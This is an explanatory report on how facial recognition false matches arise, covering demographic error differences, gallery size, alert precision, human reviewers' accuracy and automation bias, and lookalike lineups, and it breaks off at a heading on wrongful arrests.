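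The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog's summary of a Guardian article, reports that the inspectorate found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Earlier that month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had announced an independent watchdog for police use of such technology.

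### Summarising the differences in one number

Buyers who compare hundreds of algorithms want a single figure for fairness, and NIST devoted a 2022 report, NISTIR 8429, to how to produce one. NIST's one-to-one tables, last updated in March 2025, divide people into 50 groups by five regions, five age bands and two sexes. For each algorithm, the tables list the lowest and highest false match rate (FMR) of any group and several summary measures of the spread.

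The simplest measure of the gap between groups is the *worst-to-best ratio*, the highest group's false match rate (FMR) divided by the lowest group's. It is easy to understand, but it uses only two of the 50 groups and leaves out how common false matches are. The British figures show how this omission can mislead. The ratio of Black women's false positive rate to white men's is 8.5 at a threshold of 0.70, 24 at 0.75, and infinite at 0.80, where white men had no false positives. Over the same range, the rate for Black women fell from 71.6% to 9.9%. Choosing the threshold with the lowest ratio would therefore mean choosing the one that wrongly flags the most people in every group.

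The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality, uses the rates of all 50 groups. NIST defines it as the average absolute difference between groups, divided by the average rate. It is zero if all groups have the same FMR. It doesn't show which groups are worse off, or whether they are few or many. If one group out of 50 has ten times the FMR of each of the others, the coefficient is the same as if half the groups had 1.85 times the FMR of the other half. Like the ratio, it also stays the same if every group's FMR is multiplied by 100.

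NIST's tables also compare groups, such as women with men or people born in East Africa with people born in Eastern Europe. These comparisons show which group has the higher error rate, but each rate is an average over many smaller groups. The average for women, for instance, would hide a rate like that of the Nigerian women over 65.

### Scores as evidence in court

Group differences also affect how strong a high score is as evidence. Forensic laboratories increasingly convert scores into *likelihood ratios*, which the rule for updating odds requires. A laboratory learns the conversion from pairs of images whose identities it knows. If it uses one conversion for everybody, the ratio will be too high for groups in which pairs of images of different people tend to get high scores.

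*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) measured this effect with computer-generated faces. The study used 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups, shown in simulated passport photographs, everyday scenes, security camera stills and video. Geradts tested eight systems, including a commercial one that forensic laboratories use.

On camera stills and video, all the systems made false matches for South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces at two to three times the average rate, and almost none for European faces. Across seven of the systems, the likelihood ratio was on average about twice too high for Indonesian faces and about 2.6 times too low for Northern European ones, compared with the mean of all groups. So a reported ratio of 1,000 should have been nearer 500 for an Indonesian suspect and 2,500 for a Northern European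 one.

Image quality explained little of the gap. After Geradts corrected for quality, sex, age and features such as glasses, the effect of ancestry on scores for pairs of images showing different people fell only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. This supports NIST's view that false matches have a cause other than poor photography.

Artificial faces can exaggerate group differences in error rates, because the image generator may make faces from some groups look too alike. Geradts discarded 70% of the generated West African faces as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. Using a second generator roughly halved the group differences in likelihood ratios.

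Geradts therefore repeated the tests on photographs of real people. In two sets, White faces again had by far the lowest FMR, at 0.13 to 0.17 times the average. The differences in likelihood ratios were about as large as for artificial faces in one set and about a third as large in the other, which had clearer photographs. The order of the remaining groups was less stable, with Black faces having a below-average FMR in one set and the highest in the other.

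Error rates hardly differed between groups on artificial passport photographs, which seems to conflict with NIST's results for high-quality portraits. Part of the reason may be that Geradts had removed artificial people whose portraits were too similar, which also removed many of the pairs most likely to match falsely. In the clearer of the two sets of real photographs, the highest group's false match rate was still 6 to 19 times the lowest group's, depending on the system.

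### The industry's reply

In February 2020 the Security Industry Association, an American trade group, published *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, which argues that critics have misread NIST's study.

The association says that the differences were "undetectable" in the most accurate algorithms. NIST had named six suppliers whose search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives, including suppliers to the FBI and US border control. This is a good argument against the idea that bias is inherent in the technology, and the results of the best algorithm in Grother's 2026 chart support that argument. However, NIST's 2019 search test used only American mugshots, so it could not show how the six would perform on travellers from around the world. Accurate algorithms also do not always have small differentials. CloudWalk's did not, and the newest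 system in Geradts's study had the largest differences in likelihood ratios on video, although it was the most accurate on camera stills.

The association also stresses that the error rates are low in absolute terms. It gives the example of an algorithm with an FMR of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. Only four of 116 algorithms exceeded 1% for any group in the American mugshots. However, the Innovatrics algorithm had a rate of 1 in 72 (about 1.4%) for one group, even on good portraits. A rate of 0.1% is low for a single comparison, but a search of 1,000 people at that rate would produce one false match on average.

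The association points out that some of the highest rates may come from faulty data. One very accurate algorithm had an FMR of about 1% for people from Somalia and 0.07% for people from neighbouring Ethiopia, although the largest ethnic groups in the two countries are closely related. Mislabelled records could produce such a gap and may also inflate other extreme figures, perhaps including the one for older Nigerian women. Mislabelling is unlikely to explain the British results, because the laboratory photographed the volunteers itself and checked anomalous searches by hand.

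The association also quotes NIST's statement that false positive differentials are "immaterial" in investigative searches by police. This is true of the length of the candidate list and nearly true of who appears on it. In the British test, with equal numbers of searches for each group and no threshold, Black women made up 20% of the wrong people ranked first and white men 13%. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% and white men 4%.

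But investigators often see the scores too. If comparisons between different people from one group tend to produce higher scores, a wrong candidate from that group will look more convincing. An officer who reads "93%" as strong evidence, as the officer in the Dillon case apparently did, would be misled more often about members of that group.

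## How many innocent people will a search flag?

A system that almost never confuses two people can still flag more innocent people than wanted ones, because each search makes many comparisons and, in some uses, nearly everyone searched is innocent. Without a threshold, a search flags somebody even when the person sought is not in the gallery.

### From one comparison to a whole gallery

Suppose the software compares a person who is not in the gallery with each of the N people who are. Each comparison has a probability of 1 − FMR of correctly producing no match. The search returns nobody only if all N comparisons produce no match. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of that is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times, so the probability of at least one false match is:

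FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is far below 1, this is nearly N × FMR, so a gallery ten times as large produces ten times as many false alarms. The table shows both figures for an FMR of one in a million, the rate Apple gives for its phone lock.

| People in the gallery | N × FMR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 100% | 63% |
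| 12 million | 1,200% | over 99.99% |

N × FMR is the average number of false matches per search, here 12, so the 1,200% is not a probability. An error rate good enough for a phone is therefore too high for searching a national database. To keep the FPIR at 1 in 1,000 with 12 million people, the FMR would have to be about 1 in 12 billion. According to Grother, the usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the gallery grows, which increases misses.

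Grother applies the formula to a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats. With an FMR of one in a million, the FPIR is 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the system will wrongly flag about five of them. These errors would probably not be spread evenly, because a regular customer who closely resembles someone on the list may be flagged on every visit.

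### Algorithms that depart from the formula

Most search algorithms compare the probe with each gallery entry in turn, as the formula assumes, but NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* says that a significant minority do not. Some algorithms adjust each score based on the other scores from the same search. In a made-up example from NIST, this raises the best candidate's score from 9.81 to 10.00 and lowers the runner-up's from 6.63 to 5.03. Other algorithms link the gallery's templates in a graph and follow the links towards likely candidates, skipping most of the comparisons.

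*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found that the FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows for some of these algorithms. They came from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks, the same six developers whose search algorithms showed no detectable group differences in false positives. A constant FPIR can still be high. Adjusted scores are also harder to interpret, because the score for two photographs can change when the rest of the gallery changes.

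### Who is in the gallery, and who is searched

The simple formula uses one FMR for everybody. Grother extends it to several groups by multiplying three things: who is searched, who falsely matches whom, and who is in the gallery. For searches of people from group i who are not in the gallery, the expected number of false matches is approximately:

false matches = pᵢ × (FMRᵢ₁ × n₁ + FMRᵢ₂ × n₂ + …)

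Here pᵢ is the number of searches for people from group i, n₁ is the number of people from group 1 in the gallery, and FMRᵢ₁ is the false match rate between groups i and 1.

In Grother's earlier two-group example, a thousand searches for each group would produce about 200 false matches for the smaller group and 8 for the larger, because the smaller group's false match rate is 100 times as high.

Over-representation can also produce a gap in FPIR when the algorithm treats both groups alike. In a made-up gallery with 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, the FMR is one in a million within each group and one in ten million between them. A search for someone from group A has an FPIR of 0.91%, compared with 0.19% for group B, because the gallery contains more people whom a member of group A might resemble.

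That is the risk to the person in front of the camera. The table shows the risk to people in the gallery for two ways of dividing 20,000 non-mated searches between the groups.

| Searches for A and B | False matches to people in A | False matches to people in B | Per 1,000 enrolled in A | Per 1,000 enrolled in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 99 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 18,000 and 2,000 | 164 | 4 | 18 | 4 |

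When police search for people from groups A and B equally often, an enrolled person from group A is no more likely to be falsely matched than one from group B. When 90% of the searches are for people from group A, its enrolled members are almost five times as likely to be falsely matched as group B's. So if police both enrol and search for one group more often, its members face a higher risk of a false match, both when they are on camera and when they are enrolled in the gallery, even if the algorithm is unbiased.

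Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch tested this "watchlist imbalance effect" in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) by running ArcFace, an open-source system, on real photographs of about 13,000 people. In single comparisons, two women were falsely matched almost four times as often as two men, and a man and a woman about a tenth as often as two people of the same sex. When men made up 75% of the gallery, a search for a man was nearly as likely to produce a false match as a search for a woman, and at 90% it was more likely. The formula somewhat overestimated the false positive rates but closely predicted the ratio between women's and men's rates.

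The number of people from each group in the gallery also affects the group differences that NIST measures in searches. The gallery for its eight-group test holds 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, according to NIST. If the algorithm in Grother's chart compares faces one by one, this difference in numbers explains a factor of about 3.4 in the 30-fold gap between the two groups' false positive rates, leaving a gap of about ninefold. West African women are the smallest group, with 10,675 people, so the same correction would widen their gap with Eastern European women.

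Drozdowski and colleagues suggest varying the threshold by group as a possible remedy for future research to examine. Another possible remedy is to balance the gallery with artificial faces. NIST recommends setting one threshold for everyone, based on the group with the highest FPIR. This protects that group but increases misses in every group.

### What share of alerts are correct?

A low FPIR means that the system flags few of the innocent people it searches for. It does not mean that few of the people it flags are innocent. The share who are correctly flagged, the precision, follows from Bayes' rule, the rule for updating odds. If w is the share of searches that are mated, then correct alerts make up w × (1 − FNIR) of all searches and false alerts make up (1 − w) × FPIR. Ignoring mated searches that return the wrong person:

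precision = w × (1 − FNIR) ÷ [w × (1 − FNIR) + (1 − w) × FPIR]

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on a watchlist. A system that detects 90% of those 10 produces 9 correct alerts. The number of false alerts depends on how often it wrongly matches the other 99,990 people to the watchlist.

| FPIR | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
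| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

At an FPIR of 1 in 1,000, the system does not flag 99.9% of innocent passers-by, yet about 92% of the people it flags are innocent. Detecting all ten wanted people instead of nine would raise the precision only from 8% to 9%. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect. The table's assumption that a stricter threshold causes no extra misses is optimistic, but even if detection fell to 80% at an FPIR of 1 in 10,000, the precision would be 44%.

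Precision also depends on where the camera is, because that affects how many wanted people pass it. If only one wanted person passes in the same crowd, the precision at 1 in 10,000 falls from 47% to 8%. If none passes, every alert is false. NIST contrasts watchlist searches, where nearly everyone searched is absent from the gallery, with aircraft boarding, where nearly everyone is supposed to be in it. An algorithm whose matches are almost always right at a boarding gate can therefore produce mostly false alerts in the street, even at the same threshold.

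Lengthening a watchlist produces more false alerts but doesn't necessarily reduce precision. Suppose the list in the example has 1,000 names and the FMR is one in a million, which gives an FPIR of about 1 in 1,000. With 10,000 names, officers would have about 1,000 innocent people to deal with instead of 100. If the added people were just as likely to pass the camera, correct alerts would also rise from about 9 to about 90, so precision would stay near 8%. Precision falls if the operator adds people who are unlikely to be in the area, such as those wanted for minor offences hundreds of miles away.

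### When the culprit is not in the gallery

Because an investigative search always returns candidates, the share who are innocent depends mainly on how often the culprit is in the gallery.

Suppose the culprit is in the gallery in 60% of cases, and the algorithm ranks the culprit first in 99% of those. Out of 1,000 searches, 600 have the culprit in the gallery, and 594 of those rank the culprit first. The other 406 searches rank an innocent person first, 6 because the algorithm made a mistake and 400 because the culprit wasn't in the gallery. About 41% of the first-ranked candidates are therefore innocent, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise the algorithm as 99% accurate.

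A perfect algorithm would only reduce the 41% to 40%. The share would be about 11% if the culprit were in the gallery in 90% of cases, and about 70% if the culprit were there in 30% of cases. An investigator rarely knows how likely the culprit is to be in the gallery. A mugshot database may include a habitual burglar but not a first offender, and a state's driving-licence database may not include a visitor from another state.

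Longer candidate lists contain far more innocent people. If each of the 1,000 searches returned 50 different people, at most 600 of the 50,000 names could be correct, so at least 98.8% would be wrong. Most of the people wrongly listed may never hear from the police.

A threshold would remove most of the innocent first-ranked candidates. With an FPIR of 1% and an FNIR of 10%, the 1,000 searches would return about 540 correct candidates and 4 innocent ones from the non-mated searches. The police would lose about 54 correct leads and avoid about 400 false ones. With poor images from security cameras, they could lose many more correct leads.

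### Why larger galleries contain closer lookalikes

Adding people to a gallery increases the chance that the culprit is in it. It also makes the best wrong candidate look more like the culprit, because each added person can raise the highest score among the wrong candidates but never lower it.

If the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, the highest of N scores will typically be near the level that one pair in N reaches. That level is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average in a gallery of 1,000, 4.3 in a gallery of 100,000, and 5.2 in a gallery of 12 million. If a blurred photograph of the culprit scores 4.8 standard deviations above that average against the culprit's own mugshot, the culprit would probably rank first in the gallery of 100,000 but probably below a lookalike in the gallery of 12 million. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, partly because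 large galleries contain twins and siblings.

An annex to NIST's 2019 study shows the same tendency in the scores from 331,254 non-mated searches of galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people. The larger gallery tended to give higher scores because it contained more similar people.

A larger gallery can therefore reduce the number of false leads. If expanding it raised the share of cases in which the culprit is present from 40% to 60%, the share of first-ranked candidates who are innocent would fall from about 60% to 41%. But the remaining innocent candidates would tend to resemble the culprit more closely, so they would be more likely to mislead a reviewer or a witness.

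### Detecting that the person is absent

A system could avoid many of these errors by recognising when the person sought is not in the gallery. Systems usually do this with a threshold. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) tried a different method that uses the other photographs of the first-ranked person.

They reason that a wrong candidate often ranks first because of something incidental to one photograph, such as an expression, a beard or the lighting. That person's other photographs may lack the feature and so rank much lower. If the candidate is the right person, their other photographs should also rank near the top.

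The researchers used two academic collections of photographs. For each person, they took the most recent photograph as the probe and put four others in the gallery. They searched once with those four in place (a mated search) and once with them removed (a non-mated search). They then trained a small neural network to tell the two kinds of search apart from the ranks of the first-ranked person's three other photographs. Half of the test searches were mated, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

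With mugshot-quality probes from the larger collection, the method was right in 87.8% to 98.6% of searches, depending on the recognition algorithm and the group of people. Accuracy varied much more with degraded images. On probes shrunk from 224 by 224 pixels to 28 by 28, it was at or near chance with an older algorithm, FaceNet. With the newer AdaFace algorithm, the method was right for African American men in 97.7% of searches using the original images, 97.4% using blurred ones and 93.3% using shrunken ones. For people wearing sunglasses, it was right in 93% to 96% of searches with AdaFace and another recent algorithm, TransFace.

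In the example of 1,000 investigative searches, a method that was 97.7% accurate for both right and wrong first-ranked candidates would reject all but about 9 of the 406 innocent people, but it would also reject about 14 of the 594 correct leads. The share of innocent people among the remaining candidates would fall from 41% to under 2%, or to about 5% if the method were 93.3% accurate.

The comparison with thresholds is less convincing. On the original images of African American men, a threshold was right only 71.4% of the time, but Bhatta and colleagues had set it for an FPIR of 1 in 10,000. If it achieved that rate, almost all its errors were misses, and it rejected about 57% of the correct candidates. A less strict threshold might have been much more accurate overall. CAFace, a method that combines several gallery photographs, did slightly better than the new method on shrunken images,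 with 93.5%, but much worse on the originals.

The experiment was easier than police work in several ways. It used a separate model for each group and type of image damage, but police may not know either for certain. The blur, low resolution and air turbulence were simulated. The method also needs at least one additional photograph of the first-ranked person, and the main results used three. The paper cites a NIST test set with 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, an average of about two each. Many people in a similar gallery would therefore have too few photographs for the version tested.

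The galleries were also small, with at most several thousand people, all from the same demographic group as the probe. In a gallery of millions, the best lookalike may resemble the culprit in every photograph, not just one. An identical twin almost certainly would. The twin's other photographs would then also rank near the top, and the method could wrongly indicate that the search had found the right person.

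## Does human review catch the errors?

Reviewers catch many false matches but miss a substantial share, and they reject many correct ones. In a 2026 experiment, untrained people caught 91.5% of the easier false matches made by commercial algorithms, but 79% of the hardest ones tested. Trained examiners do better. Asking a witness to confirm a match adds less protection than it appears to, because someone who looks enough like the culprit to cause a false match can also fool the witness.

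### What a reviewer has to do

Police forces and governments often answer concerns about false matches by saying that a person checks every result, as the Home Office did about the Police National Database. An investigative search depends almost entirely on this check because it returns candidates whether or not the culprit is in the gallery. Grother therefore treats the algorithm and the reviewer as a single system whose false alarm rate depends on both.

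A reviewer who rejected every candidate would prevent every false match but never find a culprit. Evaluating human review therefore requires measuring both how often the reviewer accepts a wrong candidate and how often the reviewer accepts the right one. If the two rates are equal, the review adds no information.

Comparing photographs of strangers is much harder than recognising a friend. According to *Peepers & Pixels*, 300 untrained people averaged 89.9% on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses clear frontal photographs. On the harder Kent test, 60 untrained people averaged 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

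### Choosing from eight candidates

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on the kind of candidate list that Australian passport staff check for fraud. Software from Cognitec, which also made the algorithm for the British police database, searched over a million passport photographs and returned the eight faces closest to the applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched.

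The 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists as part of their job were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for 48 untrained people. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50% but never detected a fraud. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%. Individual passport staff scored between 20% and 85%, and their scores were unrelated to their years of service.

The task was difficult partly because the photographs of adults were almost ten years apart on average, and a third of the applicants were children. But reviewers also did badly on lists without the applicant, where ageing could not be the reason. White and colleagues suggest the software had found faces that were more confusing than those researchers could pick by hand from a small collection.

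Better algorithms can make human review less accurate. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Clothier and colleagues that compared candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. The wrong candidates on the newer algorithms' lists looked more like the person in the probe image. Examiners using those lists were less likely to pick the right person when the list included them, and less likely to reject the list when it didn't.

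Longer candidate lists also cause more errors. In an experiment by Heyer and colleagues, which Argueta and colleagues also describe, Australian government face examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. They made more false identifications and found the right person less often on the longer lists.

### False matches from four commercial algorithms

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, measured how well people catch the errors of current commercial software. The researchers used four algorithms, which they call A, B, C and D, to compare good frontal photographs of 2,087 people. Each algorithm missed at most 1% of true matches at the thresholds tested.

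For each algorithm, the researchers chose false matches from three bands of similarity scores:

- lower: scores that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people reach
- medium: between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000
- higher: between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million

The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs in each band, leaving out twins. Each of the 801 untrained reviewers saw the nine false matches from one algorithm, mixed with three correct matches. They chose one of seven answers for each pair, from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. They had no time limit and didn't know the algorithm's result.

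This table gives the share of false matches that reviewers caught.

| Algorithm | Lower | Medium | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 90% | 84% |
| B | 93% | 89% | 76% |
| C | 89% | 89% | 71% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| All four | 91.5% | 90% | 79% |

Most of these percentages can be calculated from two other figures in the study. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well reviewers tell the two kinds of pair apart, and the *criterion*, c, measures how inclined they are to answer "different". Reviewers wrongly accept a share Φ(−c − d′/2) of false matches, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For algorithm C in the higher band, d′ is 1.06 and c is 0.02, which gives Φ(−0.55), or 29%.

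Reviewers missed 8.5% of the false matches in the lower band and 21% in the higher band. (Detection rates therefore fell from 91.5% to 79%, not by "more than half", as the paper's discussion says.) Reviewers also accepted only 67% of the correct matches, although these had higher scores than any of the false ones. They may have leaned towards "different" because three quarters of the pairs showed different people. The researchers also counted "not sure" as "different".

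In the higher band, reviewers missed 29% of algorithm C's false matches and 16% of algorithm A's. An agency that chose between the two on accuracy alone would not learn of this difference. However, each figure is based on only three pairs of faces, so one or two unusually similar pairs could account for much of the gap.

### Why a stricter threshold leaves more convincing errors

Raising the similarity threshold removes the lowest-scoring false matches, which are usually also the pairs that look least alike to people. The reviewer then has fewer errors to catch, but those that remain are harder to recognise.

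Lowering the threshold would still let more errors through review. Suppose an algorithm makes 10 million comparisons between different people. With an FMR of 1 in 1,000, it produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers with the error rates above would accept about 880 of them. With an FMR of 1 in 100,000, it produces 100 false matches, and reviewers would accept between 20 and 30. The stricter threshold cuts the number of accepted errors by about 97%, even though reviewers are more than twice as likely to accept each one.

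The best lookalike from a gallery of 12 million people would typically be even harder to reject. Edakoth and colleagues tested pairs only up to about the one-in-a-million level, and they expect reviewers to do worse on harder pairs. They also expect the decline to extend to candidate lists, which they did not test.

People may be better at correcting an algorithm's misses than its false matches. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, a study of how algorithms sway reviewers, explains that a reviewer can see when a mask or an injury has lowered the score for two photographs of the same person. The reviewer may have no similar clue when two different people look alike.

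### Deference to the algorithm

The reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment judged each pair without knowing the algorithm's answer, but reviewers at work often know it, and it influences them. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) had 376 volunteers rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Showing them an earlier decision about a pair shifted their ratings, whether they believed it came from a computer or a person.

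Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured how this affects accuracy. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces. For each pair, participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

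The system's help raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. They could have reached 92.3% by accepting all of the system's answers, so they must often have overruled it when it was right. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, participants were less accurate with its help than without it. In 138 of the 774 judgements of those pairs, they changed a right answer to the system's wrong one, most often when they had been guessing.

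Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds. They changed their answers more often after the two-second views, which may matter wherever people approve results quickly, from passport control to military targeting. The experiment did not show that haste made people accept more of the system's errors, but six pairs may be too few to detect such an effect.

In that experiment, the system erred on pairs that its designers' real algorithm had found difficult. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people often failed to correct a simulated system even when it erred only on the easiest pairs, which more than 89% of people judge correctly on their own.

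Other information about a candidate can also affect the reviewer. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a criminal's photograph with three candidates, all of them innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar, but they were no more likely to choose it as the culprit.

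In the other task, the researchers again picked one candidate at random and described him as having committed similar crimes. Of the participants who chose somebody, 51.2% chose him. Another 26.2% chose a man described as having been in prison at the time of the crime. Participants may not have read closely, since most failed a later attention check. The two tasks also used faces of different races, so comparing them can't show whether a criminal record has a stronger effect than a score.

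In both tasks, most participants accused somebody: 74% in the first and 57% in the second.

### Trained examiners

Specialists make far fewer errors on average. In 2018 Phillips and colleagues gave a difficult test of 20 pairs to students, professional face examiners and *super-recognisers*, people with a natural talent for faces. Students made over 30% errors on average and the professional groups less than 10%, according to the researchers' account in Medical Xpress (2018). Nine of the 87 professionals had perfect scores. The conditions favoured the professionals somewhat. Examiners worked in their own laboratories with professional tools, while students used a preset computer display, according to *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*

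Researchers disagree about how much of this advantage comes from training. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* attributes it more to rigorous training and experience than to innate ability, but Stewart and Kukucka describe the measured benefits of training as small and inconsistent. Experience alone seems to make little difference. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs, and those with longer experience or more training did no better.

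Since people differ so much, testing staff and selecting the best may help more than a short course. White and colleagues recommended this in 2015. In their study, the examiners did better because they chose the wrong person less often, though they missed the right person as often as everyone else did.

People skilled at comparing faces may still defer to the system. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners received candidate lists in shuffled order. The examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top, whether or not it was the right one.

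Many people who review face searches are not specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it. Across seven federal agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### How far review reduces false leads

These error rates roughly indicate how much protection review provides. In the earlier example of 1,000 investigative searches, the first-ranked candidate was the culprit in 594 and innocent in 406. Suppose reviewers accept 67% of the right candidates and 21% of the wrong ones, as they did with the hardest pairs in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment. They would accept 398 culprits and 85 innocent people. The share of candidates who were innocent would fall from 41% to 18%, but the police would lose 196 correct leads.

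A reviewer who wrongly rejected 10% of the culprits and wrongly accepted 10% of the innocent people, roughly the error rates of the professionals in the 2018 test, would pass on 535 culprits and 41 innocent people as leads. About 7% of the leads would be wrong. Results in practice could easily be worse, because the images are poorer than those in the experiments and the lookalikes come from larger galleries.

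An untrained reviewer's agreement is therefore modest evidence that a match is correct. With the hardest pairs, reviewers accepted 67% of correct matches and 21% of false ones, so their acceptance roughly triples the odds that the match is correct. With pairs from the lower band, acceptance multiplies the odds by about eight. A rejection can be stronger evidence if the reviewer finds a definite difference. Grother thinks people may outperform software at ruling someone out, for example by finding a small feature that appears in only one image.

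An agency can't claim a particular error rate just because a person reviews its results, but it could measure the rate by mixing searches with known answers into normal work. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had died before it, which would reveal some wrong choices. They also recommend hiding scores and criminal records from the reviewer, shuffling the candidates, and having a second reviewer decide without knowing the first reviewer's answer.

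### Lineups with a lookalike

After a search, police may show a witness a lineup that includes the candidate's photograph. In the United States, a photo lineup usually contains the suspect and five *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent. Police know that a witness who picks a filler is mistaken, but they may arrest an innocent suspect if the witness picks that person. Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests, including Robert Dillon's, in which a witness picked an innocent suspect after a face search.

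Their experiment, published in July 2026, tested whether this mistake becomes more likely when the suspect comes from a larger gallery. The 104 participants were students at the University of Notre Dame. Each learned a man's face by studying one photograph of him and then sorting four more photographs of him from four of other men. After a minute's break, the participant looked at six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the man. Each participant did this for six men.

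Some lineups contained the man himself. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the closest lookalike that the ArcFace algorithm found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots. Every version of a given man's lineup had the same five fillers.

| Lineup | Chose the man or his lookalike | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
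| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect should attract no more choices than a filler. The lookalikes from the smallest gallery came close, with 8.2% of choices compared with an average of 6.4% for each filler. Those from the largest gallery attracted 20.2%, compared with 8.5% for each filler.

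The evidence is weaker for Argueta and colleagues' conclusion that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants who picked someone averaged 7.5 for confidence when the man himself was in the lineup. With lookalikes, the averages were 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2, in order of gallery size, and only the difference between the galleries of 5,000 and 24,000 images was statistically significant. These averages also include people who picked a filler, so they don't show how confident participants were about the lookalike.

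The main result also comes from a small experiment. The 20.2% is 21 choices in 104 trials, which used only six lookalikes. All the photographs showed African American men, and the participants were students who had studied a face at leisure, not people who had seen a crime.

Gallery size may not explain the whole increase. Enlarging the gallery tenfold, from 500 to 5,000 images, made almost no difference, but enlarging it another fivefold more than doubled the rate. The largest gallery came from a later version of the photograph collection, which may also have affected the result. Still, ArcFace scored the lookalikes from that gallery as much more similar to the men, and participants chose them more often.

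### Why the witness is not independent evidence

Suppose a search returns a man, an analyst agrees that he resembles the person in the probe image, and a witness then picks him from a lineup. All three results may rest on the same fact, that he looks like the culprit, and so may not be independent evidence. If he is innocent, the search found him because of that resemblance, which also makes the analyst and the witness more likely to choose him.

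The rule for updating odds shows how this weakens the evidence. The witness's choice should multiply the odds by:

probability of choosing the suspect if he is the culprit ÷ probability of choosing him if he is an innocent person whom the search selected

In the experiment, participants chose the right man 54.9% of the time. That was 6.7 times as often as they chose lookalikes from the smallest gallery (8.2%) and 2.7 times as often as they chose those from the largest (20.2%). The figures are imprecise, partly because different participants saw the man himself and the lookalikes from the largest gallery. But a court would give the witness's choice too much weight if it assumed that an innocent suspect would bear only an ordinary resemblance to the culprit. If the suspect were the culprit's identical twin, witnesses could be about as likely to choose either man, and the choice would be almost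 useless as evidence.

A witness who saw the culprit in person may still add information, such as the culprit's height or voice. Someone who has only watched the security video adds much less, because the search used an image from that video. A fingerprint, a payment record or an alibi is a better check, because it doesn't depend on the suspect's face.

Wells and colleagues' 2020 guidelines for the American Psychological Association recommend that police have evidence-based grounds to suspect someone before putting them in a lineup. Whether a face search alone provides such grounds is debatable. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless they also have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. No federal law addresses this point, according to Argueta and colleagues.

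## How have false matches led to wrongful arrests?

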